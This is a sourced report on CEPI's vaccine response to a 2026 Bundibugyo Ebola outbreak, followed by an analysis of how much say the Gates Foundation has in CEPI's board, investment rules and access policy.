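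By 13 September the country had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 8,728 cases and 4,205 deaths by 6 October, with the epidemic slowing in some areas and growing in others. About 70% of the latest deaths occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were getting care late or not at all. Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports over 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by 30 November. This is the second-largest Ebola epidemic, after the West African one.

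### Why the existing vaccine was not enough

The Canadian vaccine rVSV-ZEBOV, now sold as Ervebo, targets the surface protein of the Zaire species of Ebola virus. The Bundibugyo species has a related but different protein, so antibodies against one species may not stop the other. The Star's *Ebola outbreak* (2026) describes a small 2011 study in which researchers gave four monkeys a vaccine of this type and then infected them with Bundibugyo virus. Three survived, but all four fell ill.

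That result was promising enough to justify a trial, but not general use. Early in the outbreak, WHO's immunisation advisers recommended using Ervebo against Bundibugyo only in controlled research, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*. César Muñoz-Fontela, a virologist in Hamburg, warned that if Ervebo failed against Bundibugyo, people might also stop trusting it against the Zaire species, where it works very well.

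Nobody had finished a vaccine for the Bundibugyo species of Ebola because it seemed unimportant. It had caused only two recorded outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and in Congo in 2012, according to Wellcome's *2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026). The consultancy Dalberg's *The next Ebola outbreak is predictable* finds that funders put their money into whichever species had caused the last big outbreak. The Zaire species received most of it after 2014 and the Sudan species received some after an outbreak in Uganda in 2022, while Bundibugyo got very little.

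Research on a Bundibugyo vaccine was further along than the funding for it. IAVI (2026) cites a 2013 study in which vaccines based on the same livestock virus as Ervebo protected monkeys against Bundibugyo. Heinz Feldmann, who had helped invent Ervebo, co-wrote the study. For the second time, a vaccine that had worked in monkeys went more than ten years without a human trial, though this time CEPI existed for nine of those years.

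### What CEPI did

CEPI had supported some work on Bundibugyo before the outbreak. It helped the Uganda Virus Research Institute collect blood samples from survivors, which researchers need for measuring immune responses. On 8 January 2026, four months before the outbreak, CEPI and the European Union announced a grant of up to $26.7 million for vaccines that would each protect against several filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola and Marburg. CEPI's *Ambitious research to develop multivalent vaccines against multiple deadly filoviruses* (2026) lists Bundibugyo among the targets. But the researchers still had to design the vaccines and compare them in animals, so the project came far too late for this epidemic.

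CEPI responded quickly to the outbreak, choosing three vaccine candidates on 1 June, none of them yet in clinical development (CEPI, 2026). It promised up to $50 million for Moderna's RNA vaccine, up to $8.6 million for an Oxford vaccine based on ChAdOx1, and an initial $3.2 million for IAVI's candidate (ASCP, *CEPI To Donate Around $60M To Moderna, Others*, 2026). CEPI later added a candidate from Public Health Vaccines and, in August, a fifth from the Egyptian company Minapharm, with up to $16.5 million in funding (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). It also paid $4.17 million for studies of whether Ervebo and other vaccines against the Zaire species produce a useful immune response to Bundibugyo (CEPI, *New studies to test whether existing Ebola vaccines can generate immune responses*, 2026).

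The Oxford vaccine entered phase 1 within 12 weeks and Moderna's within 13. The efficacy trial, Tumaini (Swahili for "hope"), opened in the Congolese city of Bunia in late October with Ervebo alone. Like the trial in Guinea, it recruits the contacts of confirmed patients. In November, WHO announced in *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) that expert groups had recommended adding the Oxford and Moderna vaccines. The first volunteers received the Oxford vaccine on 30 November, when Moderna's doses were already in the country.

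Gavi set aside up to $40 million so that manufacturers could start production before the results were available and have a supply ready if a vaccine works. It has provisionally secured up to 1.5 million doses of one candidate, according to *Gavi Deals Secures Access To Ebola Bundibugyo Candidate Vaccine* (Cullinan, 2026).

The Gates Foundation directed its own emergency money outside CEPI. Of the $15 million it committed in May, $5 million was for the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and $5 million was for WHO's African office, allAfrica reported. The foundation and Wellcome also added to the budget for four research projects outside CEPI, according to Global Health EDCTP3's *Four new projects launched to respond to Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026).

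### How CEPI defends its record

CEPI's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* attributes the lack of a Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine to the market, because outbreaks are too rare to offer predictable sales. This is true but a poor defence of CEPI, which exists because companies do not invest in such vaccines. At its launch, CEPI had planned to look into vaccines against several strains of Ebola.

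CEPI makes a better case in its *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026). Nobody knows which virus will cause the next outbreak, so CEPI thinks it should prepare for whole families of viruses and keep adaptable platforms ready. Its work on other filoviruses had already produced vaccine designs, laboratory tests and trained partners. Once the Serum Institute of India had the starting material, it made trial doses of the Oxford vaccine in two weeks. By CEPI's count, a vaccine of this type reached phase 1 in half the time a similar one took in 2014.

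The efficacy trials also support this argument. In West Africa, the ring trial began a year after Guinea's first reports, although clinical-grade vials of the Canadian vaccine already existed. The Oxford vaccine had no such doses at the start, but it reached its efficacy trial about six and a half months after the outbreak was declared.

Still, that is twice as long as CEPI's goal, the "100 Days Mission", which is to have a safe and effective vaccine available within 100 days of recognising a new threat. At day 100, CEPI had two vaccine candidates in phase 1 trials. It admits that it had no substantial data on Bundibugyo from its fastest platforms and that researchers still could not measure immune responses quickly. Transport problems and a lack of cross-border agreements delayed the use of samples from survivors.

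Preparing for a whole family of viruses clearly saved time, but completing a phase 1 trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine and storing a few thousand doses in advance would probably have let the efficacy trial begin months earlier. CEPI could have afforded this, since the $8.6 million it promised for the Oxford candidate is about 0.2% of all the money it has raised. Doing the same for fifty viruses would cost $430 million at Oxford's price and $2.5 billion at Moderna's, so CEPI could not do it for every virus with every technology. But Bundibugyo would have been near the top of any sensible list of priorities because it had already caused two outbreaks, it belonged to the family that had prompted CEPI's creation, and a vaccine had protected monkeys against it by 2013.

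## What say does the Gates Foundation have in how CEPI is run?

The Gates Foundation has had a vote on CEPI's permanent board for only about three of the board's nearly nine years. It and Wellcome take turns holding one of the board's twelve voting seats. The foundation also votes in the Investors Council, the body of donors to CEPI's general fund, but it has no formal rights as a founder.

### From the interim board to the permanent one

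In CEPI's first year and a half, the founders had seats on its board. Kristensen's slides list its chair, K. VijayRaghavan of India, and someone from each of the other founders. Trevor Mundel, who represented the Gates Foundation, was one of at least 13 members. Others came from Merck, GSK, the Serum Institute of India and the American vaccine company PaxVax, so companies that might want CEPI's money helped govern it.

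The interim board was also responsible for setting CEPI's permanent governance, so Mundel helped choose the rules that ended the foundation's guaranteed place.

CEPI (2018) named the independent members of the permanent board in January 2018, and the board took over at its first meeting, in Addis Ababa on 8 and 9 March. Under CEPI's *Articles of Association* (2025), the board has twelve voting members. The board elects eight independents as individuals, and the Investors Council chooses the other four. Three of those four represent governments or international organisations that give money, and one represents foundations and other non-profit donors. WHO, the World Bank (which holds CEPI's funds), CEPI's chief executive and the chairs of two advisory bodies can attend and speak but not vote.

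No founder has a permanent seat on CEPI's board. Norway's term ended in 2019, for example, and the Investors Council gave the seat to Britain.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the members present, so the eight independent members can outvote all four investors. Borrowing money, merging CEPI with another body or dissolving it requires nine votes, three quarters of the whole board. The investors could block such a step together, but the foundation's member could not block it alone. That member is also supposed to use independent judgement in CEPI's interest, and not to act as a delegate of the donors.

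### Who has held the foundation seat

| Period | Holder | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to January 2022 | Jeremy Farrar | Wellcome |
| 2022 to about 2024 | Anita Zaidi | Gates Foundation |
| about 2024 to 2026 | Alex Pym | Wellcome |
| since 2026 | Katey Owen | Gates Foundation |

The Gates Foundation almost certainly had no voting seat between March 2018 and January 2022. CEPI's *Annual Progress Report 2019* (2019) lists Farrar as a board member in December 2019, and its *Board of Directors' Report and Annual Accounts 2020* (2020) lists him as one in March 2021. The evidence for 2018 is indirect. The progress report lists the board changes made during 2019, and none involves the foundation seat, so Farrar had presumably held it since 2018.

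The foundation could still follow the board's work. Members of the Investors Council had access to the same information as board members and could attend board meetings as observers, according to CEPI's *Programme Document* (2019).

It is slightly uncertain when Zaidi joined the board. CEPI (2022) announced in May that she had "directly replaced" Farrar, who left in January, but the same release gives May as the start date for new board members, so the seat may have been empty for a few months. Pym had held the seat for two years when Owen, the foundation's director of vaccines and neglected tropical diseases, succeeded him, according to Rogers in *Global health leaders join CEPI's Board and expert groups*. The trade publication MedNous had reported Owen's appointment by mid-April 2026 in *CEPI appoints board members*.

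Rogers calls this a "rotating" seat, but the rotation seems to be a custom. CEPI's *Investors Council Terms of Reference* (2022) provide for three-year terms and an election among the foundations, unless they all agree on another method. To win outright, a candidate needs more than half of the votes, from donors who have also committed more than half of the money. If nobody does, a runoff is won by the candidate with the highest average of the two percentages. If Gates and Wellcome were the only voters and each backed its own candidate, the votes would tie, and the foundation that had committed slightly more money would win. Since the two have given CEPI almost the same amount, it makes sense for them to take turns.

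### What the Investors Council can block

Every donor to CEPI's general fund can appoint one person to the council. Council members receive board papers at the same time as the board. The 2022 terms no longer mention a right to attend board meetings, though the council's chair can report its views to the board.

The council's strongest power is over large investments. If CEPI's chief executive wants to commit more than $100 million to a single investment, the council must approve it before the board decides. Approval takes a majority of the members' votes, and the members in favour must also account for more than half of the donors' financial commitments. Commitments for the current funding period count in full, and those for earlier periods count half.

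The Gates Foundation's contributions to CEPI 1.0 and CEPI 2.0 therefore give it a weight of:

0.5 × $120m + $155.28m = $215.28m

All donors together contributed roughly $2.6 billion in the first period and $1.7 billion in the second, which gives a total weight of about $3 billion. The foundation's share is therefore about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate counts every CEPI donor and all their money, while only donors to the general fund with a current agreement sit on the council. Leaving out the COVID-19 money, for example, raises the share to just under 10%.

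On any of these assumptions, the foundation is far from being able to block an investment alone. Even Germany and Britain, the two largest donors, would together have less than 45% of the total weight if all their money counted in full. To block one, the foundation would need the support of several large governments or a majority of the members. When members are counted, it has one vote, the same as Ethiopia, which had given $97,000 by the end of 2020.

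The $100 million rule also applies to few of CEPI's decisions. Its COVID-19 commitments to Novavax and to Oxford and AstraZeneca were well above the threshold, but its largest grant for a Bundibugyo vaccine, up to $50 million for Moderna, was below it. CEPI's *Executive and Investment Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) lets a committee of board members approve investments of up to $50 million without a vote of the full board. The board's chair normally leads this committee, and the rules do not reserve a place on it for any donor.

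Changes to CEPI's articles go to the Members Meeting, which consists of the voting board members and the Investors Council. A change needs the votes of two thirds of all members, as well as separate majorities of the independent members and the investors. The foundation has a veto only over the plan for distributing CEPI's assets if CEPI closes. That plan requires a unanimous vote, so any member could block it.

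The council's latest published terms appear to be those of December 2022. CEPI has amended its articles since then, most recently in April 2025, but the current version has the same threshold and four investor seats.

### What happens if the money stops

The foundation's votes depend on a signed funding agreement. A donor whose agreement runs out can stay on the council as an observer for six months, or longer if two thirds of the members agree. Observers cannot vote and do not receive the board's papers. A donor that pays late also becomes an observer, and one that has made a public pledge but not signed an agreement can be an observer at most.

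The rules treat a board member from a donor organisation as having resigned if the donor has not signed a new agreement within three months of the old one expiring. The council then holds a new election.

This could soon matter for Owen, since the Gates Foundation has not publicly pledged anything for CEPI 3.0. If its present agreement ends with CEPI 2.0 on 31 December 2026, it would have to sign another by the end of March 2027 or lose the seat. The agreement may run longer, and a donor can sign a new one before announcing it. Still, under the rule, the foundation sits on the board as a current donor, regardless of its founding role in 2017.

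### Influence without a vote

Votes are a poor measure of the foundation's influence, because it also employs, funds or used to employ many of the people CEPI consults. Rajeev Venkayya, for example, joined the permanent board as an independent member in 2018, when the foundation had no seat. He knew the foundation's thinking well, having been its director of vaccine delivery, in charge of about $500 million a year, and its representative on the board of the vaccine-buying alliance Gavi. By 2018 he ran the vaccine business of the Japanese drug company Takeda, which was developing a polio vaccine with a grant from the foundation. These ties are not evidence that he took instructions from the foundation, and his employer's interests were surely more pressing.

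The foundation also had ties to CEPI's scientific advisory committee, which recommends which vaccines to fund. Its 24 voting members in December 2019 included Penny Heaton, who by then led the foundation's medical research institute, and Ralf Clemens, a consultant to the foundation. CEPI's *Summary of proceedings* (2018) for a call that September lists ten guests from outside CEPI, three of them from the Gates Foundation, more than from any other organisation. This influence probably matters more than a board vote, because most proposals that the scientists reject never reach the board. The foundation has it partly because few other funders employ as many vaccine specialists.

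Wellcome has had at least as much access as the Gates Foundation. It held the foundation seat for the first four years and hosted CEPI's London office. It also had a permanent place on the group that coordinates CEPI's work with regulators and aid agencies, which the Gates Foundation did not have.

The foundation has much more power at Gavi, which reserves a board seat for it, than at CEPI. In 2025 it promised Gavi $1.6 billion, nearly six times what it has given CEPI in total, and co-hosted Gavi's funding summit with the European Union, according to Gavi's *World leaders recommit to immunisation amid global funding shortfall*. Its power at Gavi gives it some indirect influence over CEPI's work, because a company is more likely to finish developing a vaccine if it expects Gavi to buy it.

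Gavi has no say in CEPI's spending, however. In 2018 Norway wanted to route some of its CEPI money through Gavi, whose finance arm could sell bonds against Norway's future payments to make the money available sooner. Gavi proposed that an independent group review CEPI's application and that Gavi's board stay out of CEPI's investment decisions.

Critics have long objected to these grants and board seats. In 2008 Arata Kochi, then head of WHO's malaria programme, complained in a memo that the foundation's dominance of malaria research made independent reviews hard to get, because so many leading scientists depended on its money. In a 2022 investigation, Politico and the German newspaper Welt argued that the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, Gavi and CEPI had taken over much of the international response to COVID-19 with little public oversight, and reported that the four organisations had spent at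 least $8.3 million on lobbying in the United States and Europe.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, responded to this kind of criticism in his 2023 annual letter. He accepted that the foundation's money and contacts give it influence that many others lack, and said it would keep using that influence where it saw a way to save lives.

Suzman defends the foundation's aims, but critics object that nobody outside the foundation can remove the people who choose those aims. This objection is weaker at CEPI than at Gavi, because governments provide most of CEPI's money and the foundation could not get its way if they opposed it. Kochi's worry is harder to dismiss, because CEPI relies on outside experts to judge proposals and few vaccine scientists have no past Gates Foundation grant and no hope of a future one.

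### The 2018 dispute over access to vaccines

CEPI's most serious governance dispute was about what companies must promise in return for its money. Its original access policy required prices to be affordable for the people who needed a vaccine and sustainable for the manufacturer, and it required companies to share all the data from research that CEPI funded. Companies could keep the intellectual property, but CEPI had "step-in rights" to use it to get the vaccine made if a company pulled out. CEPI's board was to review the contracts.

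Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer and Takeda objected to the policy. In December 2018 CEPI replaced it with a shorter one that kept the general aim of fair access but dropped much of the detail, including the board's review of contracts. From then on, the terms depended mainly on what CEPI negotiated with each company.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) led the criticism, arguing that the new policy no longer guaranteed affordable vaccines. CEPI replied that the old policy was idealistic but unworkable, because several manufacturers had said they could not sign contracts under it. It insisted that its commitment to access had not changed. It could still continue the research if a partner dropped out, and move production to another manufacturer if the first one agreed.

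Published accounts of the dispute do not record the Gates Foundation's position. It had no vote on the board at the time, because Farrar held the seat for foundations. The vaccine industry arguably had more access to CEPI during the dispute. Venkayya, who ran the vaccine business of one of the three companies that had objected, had a vote on the board, and all three companies had non-voting members on CEPI's scientific committee.

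CEPI was right that a strict policy is useless if no capable manufacturer will accept it. But negotiating terms case by case makes it much more important that outsiders can see the results, and CEPI has not published its contracts in full. In September 2019 it set up an Equitable Access Committee to advise the board and chief executive on applying the policy. The committee still exists and, under CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026), also checks whether CEPI is open enough about access.

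### Calls for other voices

In 2021 CEPI commissioned an outside review of whether its COVID-19 contracts had secured fair access. Sam Halabi, who led the review, concluded that CEPI's commitment was "nuanced" and "robust" but that parts of the access policy could lead to opposite conclusions. The review recommended adding someone from civil society, or another person from a poorer country, to the Equitable Access Committee, which then had only three of its usual five members. Halabi said this was because governments and companies already had plenty of representation (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI external review recommends civil society and LMIC representatives*). MSF had made a similar complaint about CEPI's board after MSF's president, Joanne Liu, left the board in 2018.

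Francisco Viegas of MSF welcomed the recommendation but told Ravelo that a review would have been unnecessary if the contracts had been public. He also thought promises of "best efforts" would be hard to enforce. Emma Wheatley, CEPI's director of access, answered that the contracts contain companies' confidential information, so CEPI cannot publish them in full without the companies' consent. CEPI had published a summary of the access terms in February 2022.

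Wheatley also said that the board and investors receive detailed summaries of these terms and can ask to see the full agreements. As a donor, the Gates Foundation can read contracts that the governments of countries with outbreaks cannot, unless they also give money to CEPI. This access may be the foundation's most valuable privilege, and it does not depend on holding the board seat.

CEPI did bring new people onto its board in May 2022, the month it published the review. Githinji Gitahi, a Kenyan, leads the African health charity Amref, and Samba Sow is a former health minister of Mali. Indonesia, by then a donor, took one of the investor seats. But CEPI appointed individuals without reserving any seats. CEPI's *People & Compensation Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) requires the committee that nominates independent members to consider geography and gender, among other things, and the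 articles require the board to take account of civil society's views.

The Pandemic Fund helps poorer countries prepare for epidemics. According to the fund's *Governing Board*, its board has 21 voting members, with equal numbers of seats for donor countries and countries that could receive money, two for civil society and one for philanthropies. Foundations therefore have one vote in 21 there, compared with one in twelve at CEPI, where neither civil society nor the countries most at risk have a guaranteed vote.
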